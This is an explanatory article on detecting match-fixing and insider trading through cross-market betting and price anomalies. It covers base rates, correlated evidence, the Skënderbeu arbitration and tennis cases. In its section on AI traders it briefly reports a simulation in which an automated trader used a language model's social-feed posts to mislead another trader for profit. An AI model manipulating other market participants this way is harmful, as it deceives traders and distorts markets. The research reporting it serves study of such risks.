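# Using cross-market anomaly detection to spot coordinated AI-enabled manipulation and fraud

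## How a price or a pattern of trades becomes evidence of cheating

Market surveillance is the search for fraud and manipulation in records of prices and trades. Exchanges and financial regulators do it for shares and derivatives, and integrity units do it for sports betting. The same task arises in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum (usually one dollar) if a stated event happens. Investigators seldom see the cheating itself, because a footballer who has agreed to lose hides it and a trading record does not show what the trader knew. Instead they see anomalies, which are prices, trades or patterns of activity that depart from what a stated model or comparison predicts. Cross-market detection extends the comparison to two or more markets, venues or data sources, because a price that looks ordinary at one bookmaker may look odd beside the prices of sixty others.

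Monitoring companies now use artificial intelligence to sift bets, traders use it to place orders, and fraudsters use it to make fake content and accounts. The reasoning that leads from an anomaly to an accusation is much older than AI, and it starts with what a price means.

### Odds as probabilities

Many bookmakers quote decimal odds, the total sum that a winning bet returns for each unit staked. At odds of 2.0, a winning ten-euro bet returns twenty euros, so the bettor breaks even in the long run if the outcome happens half the time. This break-even chance is called the implied probability and equals one divided by the odds, which gives 50% for odds of 2.0, 25% for 4.0 and 10% for 10.0.

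Bookmakers build a profit margin into every price. If a football match has odds of 1.90 on a home win, 3.60 on a draw and 4.20 on an away win, the implied probabilities are 52.6%, 27.8% and 23.8%, which add up to 104.2%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The simplest way to remove it is to divide each probability by the total, which gives 50.5%, 26.7% and 22.8%. Most of this arithmetic is unnecessary for prediction markets, where a one-dollar contract that trades at 23 cents implies a chance of about 23%.

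Converting odds to probabilities lets us measure how far they have moved. If the odds on the away side shorten from 4.20 to 2.80 within an hour, the implied probability rises from about 24% to about 36%, and a jump of twelve percentage points should be traceable to some piece of news. Bookmakers also move odds to balance the money on each side, so the implied probability can differ slightly from the true chance even in an honest market.

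### Why prices for the same event stay close together

Two bookmakers' odds on the same tennis match cannot drift far apart for long. Suppose one offers 2.10 on the first player and the other offers 2.05 on her opponent. The implied probabilities are 47.6% and 48.8%, which add up to only 96.4%. A bettor who puts 49.40 euros on the first player and 50.60 on the second gets back about 103.70 euros whoever wins. This is arbitrage, a riskless profit from a difference in price. Bets at 2.10 give the first bookmaker a reason to cut those odds, so the opportunity tends to disappear.

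On prediction markets the same trade consists of buying YES on one venue and NO on another. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, set out the condition. One of the two contracts must pay a dollar, so a riskless profit exists only when

price of YES on venue A + price of NO on venue B + trading costs on both venues < 1.

If YES is at 60 cents, NO is at 35 cents and trading costs are two cents, buying both makes a profit of three cents. Trading costs include fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, and the worse price a large order gets.

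Arbitrage gives surveillance analysts a reference price, but not every departure from it is suspect. Gebele and Matthes matched more than 100,000 events across ten venues from 2018 to 2025 and found about 6% of them on more than one venue. Even in the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from parity after costs. An arbitrageur has to tie up money on both venues until the event resolves, and many evidently decide that a few cents is not worth it.

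The mechanics of a single venue can have the same effect. Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, lists separate YES and NO contracts for each outcome of, say, a five-candidate election. A full set of YES contracts pays exactly one dollar, so a set priced at 95 cents is a bargain, but the buyer collects only at settlement. Polymarket offers a converter that releases cash immediately for some sets of NO contracts, but it has no equivalent for YES contracts. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found that price gaps clustered on the side without the converter. They estimated arbitrage profits of 1.12 million dollars, all but 32,000 of it through the converter. A price gap may therefore persist only because traders are unwilling to wait for settlement.

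Sometimes the two contracts are different bets. Kalshi, a US prediction market, settled its contract on New York's highest temperature using a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket used readings from LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Gebele and Matthes had built a matching system on language models to catch such mismatches, but both the system and the human who checked it judged the contracts equivalent.

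### The traces that a cheat leaves

To profit from a fixed match or a secret, somebody has to trade on an outcome that the market underrates. A small stake earns little, while a large one moves the price or, in a liquid market (where people can trade a lot without moving the price much), at least increases the volume. The trader also has to act before the information becomes public and loses its value. Splitting the money among many accounts makes each bet smaller, but the accounts then tend to make similar trades at about the same time. An honest trader with a better forecast faces the same constraints and leaves similar traces, so evidence of informed trading is not enough to prove a crime.

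The most familiar signal is a gap between prices. In *Using Forecasting to Detect Corruption in International Football*, Reade and Akie (2013) used odds from 63 bookmakers on more than 9,000 international matches, partly to assess a claim by the European police agency Europol about the outcomes of almost 300 of them. The method assumes that forecasters and bookmakers use the same public information, so their numbers should nearly match without manipulation. Monitors of live football and tennis now make this comparison in real time, as Forrest and McHale (2019) describe in *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport*.

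Timing is a separate signal, because a price can reach the right level suspiciously early. Research on betting during football matches suggests that neither bookmakers nor bettors foresee goals, so a surge of money on a team just before it scores is worth investigating. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) measures timing in prediction markets as the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the public news. If a contract opens at 10 cents, stands at 55 cents when the news breaks and settles at a dollar, the share is 45 divided by 90, or one half. The same high share can come from one person with classified information or from a thousand people reading the same semi-private chat group.

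Accounts can show similar behaviour even when the price does not move. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action*, the 2025 review by a company that monitors betting for sports bodies, describes a football match whose main odds stayed stable while accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly placed similar stakes on them within narrow windows of time. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) screens for company directors and employees whose trades coincide in time more often than expected by chance. It found two clusters of family members who consistently coordinated their trades. This gives investigators a lead, but a shared financial adviser may also explain the pattern.

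### From anomaly to accusation

The inference has four steps: choosing a reference, measuring the departure from it, ruling out innocent causes, and seeking corroboration from a separate source. A study of Italy's second football division, Serie B, follows all four steps without establishing cheating, which makes it more instructive than most studies that do establish it.

*Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026) uses a large European bookmaker's records of live betting on 1,097 matches from 2018 to 2021, in a league with a history of match-fixing. Its model estimates how much money bettors would be expected to stake on a team in each minute. The model combines observable facts (the team's usual following, its chances before kick-off, the score, red cards, the minute) with a hidden level of market excitement that carries over from one minute to the next. The study tracks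 the amount staked because heavy trading can hold odds steady, which can hide a fix from anyone who watches only the odds.

The screen compared each minute's actual stakes with the range the model predicted and flagged minutes when stakes exceeded the 99.8th percentile of that range. It flagged 195 minutes in 174 matches. The average stake in those minutes was about 19 times the average over all minutes.

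The model accounts for some innocent causes, such as the extra money expected on a team when its opponent has a player sent off. The rest of the search for innocent causes came afterwards, by checking whether the unusual bets won, since bettors who know the result in advance should beat the odds. After removal of the bookmaker's margin, the odds on the flagged bets implied about a 24% chance of winning, but the backed team won 17% of the time. Equal stakes on every flagged bet would have lost 40% of the money, far more than the bookmaker's average margin of about 9%. In the minutes after a flag, the opponents were more likely to score than the backed team. The match between Lecce and Brescia in February 2021 had five bursts of extreme betting on Brescia before half-time, and all of those bets lost.

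The sizes of the stakes suggest a more ordinary explanation than fixing. The bookmaker's figures are on a disguised scale, but 13 of the 20 most extreme minutes have totals close to 51, 77 or 103 units, which are roughly in the ratio 2:3:4. Single bets in round sums from a few wealthy customers would produce that pattern.

Nobody has documented a fix in any of these matches, so the findings are uncorroborated, and Winkelmann and colleagues could not test whether their screen would catch a fix. They also fitted the model to the same matches it then screened, so any undetected fixes would have helped define what counted as normal.

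When analysts investigate an alert themselves, their findings can carry legal weight. Forrest and McHale report that the Court of Arbitration for Sport has accepted monitoring results as primary evidence. Such evidence is less established in prediction markets. One screen for suspected insiders on Polymarket flagged 1,950 accounts based on their age, concentration on one event and inactivity afterwards. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has measured how many of those flags are right, and that only a legal investigation can establish whether a given trader held non-public information.

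### How often an alert is right

Even if a screen catches 90% of fixed matches and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, the chance that a flagged match was fixed depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened matches that are fixed. Nobody has measured that rate, but Sportradar classed one match in 709 as suspicious in 2025, and that figure can stand in for it. It is only a rough substitute, because it counts matches that looked suspicious to one company, which calls its own statistics indicative.

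Out of one million matches, about 1,410 are fixed and 998,590 are clean. The screen flags 1,269 of the fixed matches. It also flags 1% of the clean matches, or 9,986 false positives.

| | Fixed | Clean | Share that is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matches | 1,410 | 998,590 | 0.14% |
| Flagged by one signal | 1,269 | 9,986 | 11% |
| Flagged by two independent signals | 1,142 | 100 | 92% |

About 11% of the alerts are real. The other 89% flag honest players, who would be falsely accused if alerts were treated as accusations. For half the alerts to be real at the same catch rate, the screen's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.13%.

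Odds give the same result faster. Before the alert, the odds of a fix are 1 to 708. An alert is 90 times as likely in a fixed match as in a clean one (90% against 1%), so the odds become 90 to 708, a probability of about 11%. Statisticians call that factor of 90 the likelihood ratio, and most evidence has a far smaller one. *Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?* (Lucy, 2016) gives the example of a tennis player who would lose to a weaker opponent one time in four by accident and is certain to lose if she means to. A defeat is then four times as likely under fixing. From the borrowed base rate of 1 in 709, her defeat raises the chance of a fix to about 1 in 178. Even the factor of four is generous, since Lucy notes that there is almost no data on how people behave when they are trying to lose. Cricket became a rare exception after players confessed to deliberate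 no-balls in 2010, because their honest record was available for comparison.

At a rate of one fix in 709 matches, the 1,097 Serie B matches would include one or two fixed ones, so more than 99% of the 174 flagged matches would be clean even if the screen missed nothing. At ten times that rate, more than 90% still would be. Only 0.09% of minutes with open betting crossed the threshold, but the screen checked each match roughly 200 times, once per minute for each team, so it flagged about one match in six.

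An analyst can raise the share of alerts that are real by screening only where cheating is plausible. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) argues that regulators should screen prediction markets by category, because insiders are plausible in only about one Polymarket contract in nine. In the football example, if every fix fell within one ninth of the matches and the same screen covered only those matches, a little over half its alerts would be real. The gain comes entirely from knowing where fixes happen, and it shrinks if they also happen elsewhere.

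### Why the second signal must be independent

The jump from 11% to 92% in the table assumes that clean matches that trigger the first signal are no more likely than other clean matches to trigger the second. This is often false for real signals, because one innocent event can trigger all of them. If a striker falls ill an hour before kick-off and the news spreads through a fan forum, the odds move before the official announcement and many accounts bet the same way.

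Suppose a clean match that triggers one false alarm has a 10% chance of triggering a second, instead of the 1% it would have if the signals were independent. About 1,000 clean matches then trigger both signals, and the share of real fixes among the double alerts falls from 92% to 53%. If the chance is 30%, the share falls to 28%. If the second signal merely repeats the first, the share stays at 11%, the same as with one signal.

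A well-known warning against treating an improbable pattern as proof of wrongdoing comes from a criminal court. At the English trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two infant sons, a medical witness squared an estimated rate of cot death in similar families and arrived at 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid. Squaring is right only if the two deaths are independent, and unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The Society added that the rarity of the innocent explanation proves little by itself, because two murders may be rarer still, and that the court needed to compare how likely the deaths were under each explanation. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

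In both betting and trading cases, it is a mistake to multiply together the small chances of an odd price, an odd time and an odd group of participants, because one innocent cause may explain all three. A bank transfer or a confession is much stronger evidence than another chart because it seldom shares an innocent cause with the first chart.

### Detector, trader, forger

AI can be used to detect cheating, to trade, or to fake activity, and a single case may involve more than one of these uses. In detection, it checks more bets and accounts than people can read. Sportradar credits AI with helping to identify 682 suspicious matches in 2025, with human analysts reviewing every alert. In trading, AI chooses and places orders. The extreme case is an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that acts with little or no human direction at each step. AI can also produce the posts, songs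 or accounts that make false activity look real.

Each part of an accusation needs its own evidence. An alert from an AI detector is not evidence that the suspect used AI. Trades at machine speed point to automation, which is legal and common. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which an automated trader controlled a language model's posts on an artificial social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

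AI traders also weaken the third signal, similar behaviour across accounts. Investigators read it as a sign of common control because people who decide separately rarely move in step. Programs that rest on the same model or the same data may do so without any contact. (Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high with no agreement between their owners raise a related problem for competition law.)

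In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy, Hold or Sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, language models from three different companies, between February and November 2026. Zhang asked each model separately. When all three gave a Buy or a Sell on the same stock, they all said Buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Leaving out Hold answers probably overstates the agreement, and the data come from one person's system. Still, if three accounts had followed those calls, a monitor would have seen a striking pattern in their trades without any conspiracy behind it.

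A formula from survey statistics puts a number on how little such agreement is worth. If N sources make errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent sources. Zhang's three models, with ρ at 0.96, count as 1.03. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran simulated markets of ten agents on one small model and measured a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. More agents hardly help, since the figure can never pass 1/ρ, and it stayed flat in their tests from five agents to forty. If fifty accounts run on one model and their choices correlate that strongly, their agreement carries the weight of one or two decisions.

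Begin and colleagues traced much of the effect to preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people like. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, so an analyst who knew which model ran each account could judge the pattern better, though not conclusively. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their trading that was not explained by the gap between price and fair value. The more capable the two models in a pair, the more alike they traded, and whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

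Shared information had an even stronger effect. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely described the stock as overvalued. When all the traders were AIs, prices strayed five to seven times as far from fair value as they did with purely random traders. In a real market, this would look like a coordinated attack by every account involved, even though only the person who wrote the commentary was responsible.

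*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, by contrast, reports a Federal Reserve study in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Economists have standard measures of herding, but the survey found no study that had applied them to live trading by AI agents. Investigators therefore have no measured baseline for how similarly innocent AI traders behave, so they cannot yet say how much similarity is suspicious.

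## Football odds and the Skënderbeu match-fixing case

Investigators have a baseline for football odds that they lack for AI traders. Goals come at a fairly steady rate, bookmakers around the world update their prices on them during play, and anyone can work out roughly how those prices should move as the match goes on. UEFA, European football's governing body, relied on reports of abnormal odds movements when it excluded the Albanian club Skënderbeu from its competitions. Between 2016 and 2019, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the final appeal body for most sports, decided three appeals by the club.

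### Software first, then analysts

UEFA's Betting Fraud Detection System, which Sportradar runs, combines software with human analysts. The software calculates what the odds on a match should be and compares them, minute by minute, with the odds bookmakers offer. Before kick-off, the calculation depends mainly on the strength of the two teams. During play it also accounts for the score, the time left and any sendings-off. Ian McHale, a statistician who has given evidence at CAS, describes how such forecasting models work in *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport* (2018).

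Sportradar's Andreas Krannich told SBC News (2023) that the company monitors 30 billion odds changes a year from more than 600 betting operators. That is far more than people could read. He described the current software as powered by AI and said that it covers more than 850,000 matches in over 70 sports. AI has no other part in the Skënderbeu case, which did not depend on anyone using it to fix a match or place a bet. The club's lawyers argued about a forecasting model and the people who interpreted it.

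When the software raises an alert, analysts look for an innocent cause. A goalkeeper may have been injured in the warm-up, a coach may have rested half the team, or one bookmaker may have mistyped a price that others then copied. At least three analysts must agree that the match is suspicious before Sportradar sends UEFA a report.

Unusual betting caused by match-fixing can be hard to distinguish from unusual betting with an innocent cause. Winkelmann and colleagues note that players may save their energy in a match with little at stake, which produces poor play and odd betting without any corruption. But they also note that fixing is most likely in such matches, which typically come late in the season, especially when players are badly paid. Knowing that a match meant nothing to either team is therefore consistent with both explanations. Betting during play is also hard to analyse because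 the odds swing sharply, the relevant moments are short and bookmakers accept larger bets.

The three-analyst rule protects a club against one careless analyst, but much less against a misleading chart if all three analysts rely on it. By the survey formula used earlier for AI traders, three analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent judges.

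The comparison also doesn't show who placed the bets, because it uses the prices bookmakers offer. The bookmakers keep the individual account records, which matter more for bets on single players in other sports.

### Why late odds should lengthen

A bet on another goal late in a match suits a fixer because a team already losing 3–0 can concede a fourth without changing who wins. Winkelmann and colleagues point out that the odds on an unlikely outcome rise as time runs out, so late bets pay the most to someone who can bring it about.

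Suppose that the two teams together average 2.7 goals over 90 minutes, or 0.03 a minute. If goals arrive at random at that rate, the number still to come follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one more goal in the last t minutes is

1 − e^(−0.03 × t).

The fair odds, before the bookmaker adds a margin, are one divided by that chance.

| Minutes left | Chance of another goal | Fair odds |
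|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 15 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 6% | 17.2 |

If no goal is scored between the 80th and 85th minutes, the odds on another goal should lengthen from about 3.9 to 7.2. If they shorten to 2.5 instead, the implied probability has risen to 40%, while the model's estimate is 14%.

To justify that price, goals would have to come at a rate r of about 0.10 a minute (from 1 − e^(−5r) = 0.4), or nine in a full match. A sending-off can account for part of the gap, because a team with an extra player scores more easily. But even a sending-off that raised the total scoring rate by half would justify only a 20% chance and odds of about 5.

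At odds of 2.5 on a 14% chance, a bettor with no special knowledge loses about 65 cents of every euro staked, on average. Someone who knows that the goal is coming makes a profit of 1.50 euros for each euro. Informed bettors therefore keep betting after the odds have become terrible for everyone else. Other bettors may also follow the price movement, so its size is a poor guide to how much the fixers staked.

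The conclusion depends little on the model's settings. Serie B averaged 2.32 goals a match in Winkelmann and colleagues' data, which would put the fair odds with five minutes left at 8.3. An average of 3.3 goals would put them at 6.0. Stoppage time matters more. If the referee is sure to add four minutes, the fair odds are 2.9 in the 80th minute and 4.2 in the 85th. A model that ignored stoppage time would show a gap where none existed. The odds would still have to lengthen, because at any steady scoring rate, five minutes without a goal make another goal less likely.

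The chance of a goal is not always steady. A team that needs one goal to qualify may send everyone forward in the last five minutes, which makes both sides more likely to score. A penalty raises the chance of a goal at once, although bookmakers normally stop taking bets until the kick. An analyst has to watch the match, or at least read a good account of it, to know whether the shortening odds followed something on the pitch.

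### Three appeals

UEFA can first exclude a club from a competition through an administrative measure and later punish it through disciplinary proceedings. Skënderbeu's first appeal, CAS 2016/A/4650, challenged its administrative exclusion from the Champions League. CAS upheld the exclusion in 2016.

The Skënderbeu case was the first in which UEFA successfully used betting analysis as its primary evidence at CAS, according to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*, an account of the public benefits of its staff's research. The panel relied on an evaluation of the monitoring system by two of the university's professors, David Forrest and McHale, and wrote that it "adheres to the unrebutted findings" they made. Ian Blackshaw, a law professor and CAS member, expected the ruling to make it easier for governing bodies to punish match-fixers.

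Much of the commentary comes from interested parties. One review of the award, *UEFA's betting fraud detection system*, is by Emilio García, UEFA's head of disciplinary matters and integrity, who had been its main counsel in the case. The University of Liverpool also had a reason to stress its researchers' influence. These interests don't make the accounts wrong, but the accounts are not independent assessments.

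Skënderbeu won its second appeal, CAS 2017/A/5272, against domestic sanctions imposed by the ethics committee of the Albanian Football Association. After a hearing in January 2018, the panel set the sanctions aside because the association had no proper legal basis for imposing them. The panel did not find that the club's matches were clean. In its summary of the decision, the Court of Arbitration for Sport stressed that the outcome had nothing to do with unreliable evidence, and that the panel regarded UEFA's betting reports as "a valuable tool" for detecting and punishing match-fixing.

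On 29 March 2018, UEFA's disciplinary body held Skënderbeu responsible for match-fixing, excluded the club from UEFA's club competitions for ten years and fined it one million euros. UEFA's Appeals Body confirmed the decision four weeks later. In July 2019, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2019) announced that it had dismissed the club's appeal (CAS 2018/A/5734), leaving both penalties in place.

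The three arbitrators, José María Alonso Puig, Michael Beloff and Philippe Sands, had to consider the legal basis for punishment as well as the abnormal odds. The summary in Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/5734 KS Skënderbeu v. UEFA* (2019) begins with the principle that the rules in force at the time of the conduct determine what counts as an offence and what the penalty may be, so later rules cannot apply retroactively. UEFA therefore needed a valid rule however persuasive its betting evidence was, and the Albanian sanctions had already failed for lack of a legal basis.

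Skënderbeu then appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, and lost again. UEFA welcomed the judgment as confirmation that its detection system is "credible and reliable". That is a generous reading, because Swiss law allows the court to overturn an arbitration award on only a few grounds, most of them procedural, and the court generally accepts the arbitrators' findings of fact. Its refusal to overturn the award therefore supports the system less than a fresh examination of the odds would have.

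### What the 2019 panel accepted

In paragraphs 182 to 191 of the award, the arbitrators explained that they trusted the system because human analysts examine what the software finds and look for other explanations before anyone accuses a club. An algorithm working alone, they wrote, "would not be reliable at all".

The panel compared this arrangement with tax audits. A tax office may use software to choose which returns to examine, but the choice does not prove evasion, and an inspector still has to go through the accounts. Software can likewise be useful in betting cases without being reliable enough to convict anyone. The comparison fits less well at the inspection stage, because a tax inspector can demand new kinds of evidence, such as invoices and bank statements. Sportradar's analysts mostly study more odds, the news and the match itself, and they have no power to search a player's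 phone.

UEFA had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard, common in sports law, lies between the balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil disputes and the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. The more serious the accusation, the more convincing the evidence has to be. CAS does not express the standard as a percentage.

If comfortable satisfaction means 90% certainty, and about one match in 709 is fixed, as the previous section roughly estimated, the evidence as a whole would have to be about 6,400 times as likely in a fixed match as in a clean one. The imaginary screen in that section contributes a factor of 90, so the analysts would have to supply the remaining factor of about 70. On these figures, the panel was right to give an unexamined alert so little weight.

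When a single match has abnormal odds, either team or the referee may be responsible. If the same club keeps appearing in suspicious matches against different opponents, it becomes the obvious common factor. Suppose that one clean match in 1,000 is mistakenly reported and that a club plays 45 matches a year. Five mistaken reports in one year would happen by chance less than once in 600 million club-years.

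That calculation repeats the error in the Sally Clark trial by treating the mistakes as independent. Poor data on a small league might cause a model to misestimate the same club's chances every week, or a loyal group of supporters might always bet on late goals. An analyst can test the first explanation by checking the club's rivals, since a model with poor data on the league should flag them about as often. Matches against foreign teams provide another test because the opponent is different.

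Betting evidence is much stronger when events on the pitch also suggest fixing. The referee Joseph Lamptey appealed to CAS against a life ban from FIFA, the world governing body, for fixing a World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal. The University of Liverpool says the case involved egregious refereeing decisions and associated movements in the odds. McHale assessed the betting evidence and testified, and CAS upheld the ban. FIFA ordered a replay, which reversed the result, and Senegal went to the 2018 World Cup. Anyone could rewatch Lamptey's decisions, but an outside observer can rarely tell whether a defender let an opponent past on purpose or was tired.

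### What the club could not check

Skënderbeu objected that it could not examine the algorithm, that the analysts were anonymous, and that the experts who vouched for the system had worked for the other side. These objections are all serious, but some are stronger than others.

The secrecy of the algorithm matters least. The panel gave the software no independent weight, so the analysts' reasons mattered more than the code. A club's own expert can also reproduce much of the calculation. The late-goal example above uses one average and one line of algebra, and no plausible average turns odds of 7.2 into 2.5. Sportradar has reason to keep the details private, since competitors could copy them and fixers could learn how far odds can move without being flagged. But an expert who cannot see the settings cannot check, for example, whether the software handles stoppage time badly. A dispute over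 Indian index options has since raised the same question of how much of the evidence an accused party may see.

The analysts' anonymity is more troubling because the panel trusted them. Organised criminals are heavily involved in match-fixing, so analysts have good reason to hide their names. But a club that does not know who they are cannot ask about their experience or past mistakes. It also cannot find out whether the second and third analysts already knew the first one's verdict. If they did, their agreement means less. The panel upheld the punishment despite the anonymity. A tribunal could reduce the problem without naming the analysts by having them answer questions from behind a screen, or by letting an expert chosen by the club interview them in confidence.

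The club had its facts about the experts right. Sportradar and UEFA asked Forrest and McHale in 2015 to examine how effective and reliable the system was in football, and McHale's 2018 chapter lists their study as a commissioned report. The University of Liverpool calls the research independent and says the two professors meant it to be public, so that interested parties could understand the system's strengths and weaknesses. The study was the first of its kind, and based on its findings, UEFA decided that statistical analysis of betting markets was reliable enough to support sanctions it could defend in court. Sportradar's managing director later said that CAS had accepted the work as showing "a sound scientific basis for betting monitoring".

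A commissioned finding can still be true. Courts regularly hear paid experts, and the other side usually responds by bringing its own. The word "unrebutted" in the 2016 award matters because it means the panel had no competing analysis to weigh. Producing one requires money to hire an expert and minute-by-minute odds from many bookmakers, which Sportradar collects as a business but an Albanian football club does not.

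Forrest and McHale examined Sportradar's monitoring system as it stood in 2015, and the CAS panels ruled on reports from about the same period. After the awards, Front Office Sports' *The Threat of Sports Betting Fraud* reported that Sportradar was about to launch a retooled system. Sportradar's *UFDS* page describes the current product, the Universal Fraud Detection System, as "validated as reliable evidence". If new software changes which matches reach the analysts, or what they see when they open a file, the old validation no longer fully covers it, and someone would need to repeat the evaluation.

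### Thousands of matches and no false positive

Sportradar has claimed that none of the thousands of matches it has flagged was a false positive, but its own figures show that others have judged few of them. At the time of the Front Office Sports report, the company had classified more than 5,300 matches as suspicious, which had led to over 400 sporting sanctions and over 30 criminal convictions. Sportradar's *Driving sport's anticorruption fight* gives a later count of more than 7,100 matches and 50 criminal convictions. The number of flagged matches has since passed 9,000.

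Even if each of the 50 convictions came from a different match, they would cover only 0.7% of the 7,100 flagged matches. The sanctions cover more, but it is hard to tell how many, because one fixed match can lead to bans for six players and a single sanction, like Skënderbeu's, can rest on several matches. For most of the flagged matches, no court or disciplinary body appears to have decided whether a fix took place.

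The claim also depends on what could count as a mistake. An acquittal might count, but clubs can win for reasons unrelated to the match, as Skënderbeu did against the Albanian association. A player's denial proves little, since guilty players deny it too. An innocent explanation might emerge later, but only if somebody keeps investigating after the case is closed. And because "suspicious" describes the betting, Sportradar could maintain that a match was rightly called suspicious even after everyone agreed it was clean, in which case it could never record a false positive.

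If 50 randomly chosen flagged matches were checked and all turned out to be fixed, the true share of mistakes could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That would mean more than 400 clean matches among the 7,100 flagged. The share could be even higher because the 50 checked cases were not chosen at random. Prosecutors take the cases with the best evidence, which are the least likely to be mistakes.

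Many of the confirmations are also not independent. The University of Liverpool says that Forrest and McHale's research removed the need for physical evidence to prove a fix. That helps governing bodies, which can seldom obtain phone records or bank transfers. But it also means that a tribunal may punish a club mainly because of a betting report. Counting that punishment as one of the system's successes uses the same evidence twice. Skënderbeu's ten-year exclusion shows that arbitrators found the reports convincing, but it doesn't independently confirm them as a later confession would.

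Police investigations provide a better test of a screen because they do not start from the odds. Winkelmann and colleagues recall the Italian "Dirty Soccer" investigation of 2015, which revealed that the management of the club Catania had arranged to fix five matches to avoid relegation. Earlier research on Serie B seasons with proven fixes found that adding betting volumes to odds identified suspicious matches more reliably. Such studies can measure how many known fixes a screen catches, but they provide much less information about false alarms because nobody can certify that the other matches in those seasons were clean.

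Betting results offer a way round this difficulty. A fix that succeeds always pays, while an innocent bet wins only as often as its true chance allows. Imagine that the bets behind a large group of flagged matches should have won 35% of the time on the pre-alert odds, and that they actually won 80% of the time. If a share f of the matches were fixed, then

f + (1 − f) × 0.35 = 0.80,

which makes f about 69%. Failed fixes would push the estimate down. A more serious problem is that analysts may know the final score when they vote, and a strange bet that lost looks less sinister than one that won. The test works only if they record their verdict before the result is known. The flagged bets in Serie B, which won less often than their odds implied, would have failed it.

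Sportradar could also give the same alerts to two groups of analysts that cannot talk to each other. Each time the groups disagree about whether a match was fixed, one of them must be wrong. If they disagreed on 10% of alerts, their average error rate would be at least 5%. Agreement would prove less, because both groups might make the same mistake.

The error rate matters to clubs well before any hearing. Research on Italian football by Babatunde Buraimo and colleagues, summarised by the University of Liverpool, found that attendances fell by 16% more at clubs named in match-fixing scandals than at uninvolved clubs. A club named by mistake would have little reason to expect its supporters to react differently.

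## Suspicious bets on single players in tennis, basketball and baseball

A football fixer usually has to bribe several players or a referee. A tennis player can lose a singles match alone, a basketball player can keep his own statistics low by leaving the court, and a baseball pitcher can miss the strike zone at will. Fewer people have to keep the secret, and in team sports the fix may not change who wins, so the main odds may not move. Only the monitors, not the players or bettors, are known to have used AI in these cases.

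### A retirement in Sopot

On 2 August 2007 Nikolay Davydenko, then ranked fourth in the world, played Martín Vassallo Argüello, ranked 87th, at a small tournament in Sopot, Poland. Davydenko won the first set, yet bettors kept backing his opponent. Customers of Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other rather than against a bookmaker, staked about seven million dollars, roughly ten times the usual amount for such a match. Davydenko lost the second set and retired in the third with a foot injury. Betfair voided every bet, which it had never done before.

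The betting was anomalous because Davydenko was a strong favourite and had just won a set, yet people bet against him. But an injured foot explains this as well as a bribe does. A coach, physiotherapist or friend who knew about the injury could have bet against him while he was trying his best to win. Those bets might break the sport's rules on inside information, but the match wouldn't have been fixed.

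The ATP, which runs the men's tour, investigated for about a year and announced in September 2008 that it had found no evidence against either player. Betfair knew who its customers were, so the ATP had better betting data than investigators have in most football cases. But the ATP could not seize anyone's phone or bank records.

### Fifteen players who lost too often

In January 2016 BuzzFeed News and the BBC published an investigation, *The Tennis Racket*, based partly on leaked files from the Sopot inquiry. They reported that the inquiry's investigators had told the tennis authorities in 2008 that 28 players deserved a closer look, and that nobody had followed this up. The authorities denied suppressing evidence.

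BuzzFeed also ran its own analysis, using the opening and closing odds from seven bookmakers on about 26,000 men's matches from 2009 to 2015. It converted the odds into implied probabilities and kept the matches in which the probability had moved by more than ten percentage points. For each of the 39 players who had lost more than ten of these matches, it simulated the same matches a million times, using the opening odds as the player's true chances, and counted how often the simulated player did as badly as the real one. Fifteen players had records that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and for four of them the probability was below one in 1,000.

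Chance explains few of the fifteen flagged records, although one objection was, correctly, that anyone who tests many players will find some unlucky ones. Testing 39 honest players at the 5% level should flag only about two. The four most extreme records remain significant even after a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 39 to give 0.13%.

The choice of reference price is a much more damaging problem. A player whose odds lengthen sharply before a match is often ill, tired or injured, and only the closing odds include that news. Suppose that bookmakers open a player at a 50% chance of winning in each of 20 matches, and that accurate information about his health lowers this to 35% by the start. The probability that he loses at least 15 of the 20 is about one in fifty at the opening odds, but one in four at the closing odds. An honest player whose injuries become known to bettors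 before his matches would therefore look like a fixer. The requirement of more than ten losses made the problem worse, because it selected players partly for having lost.

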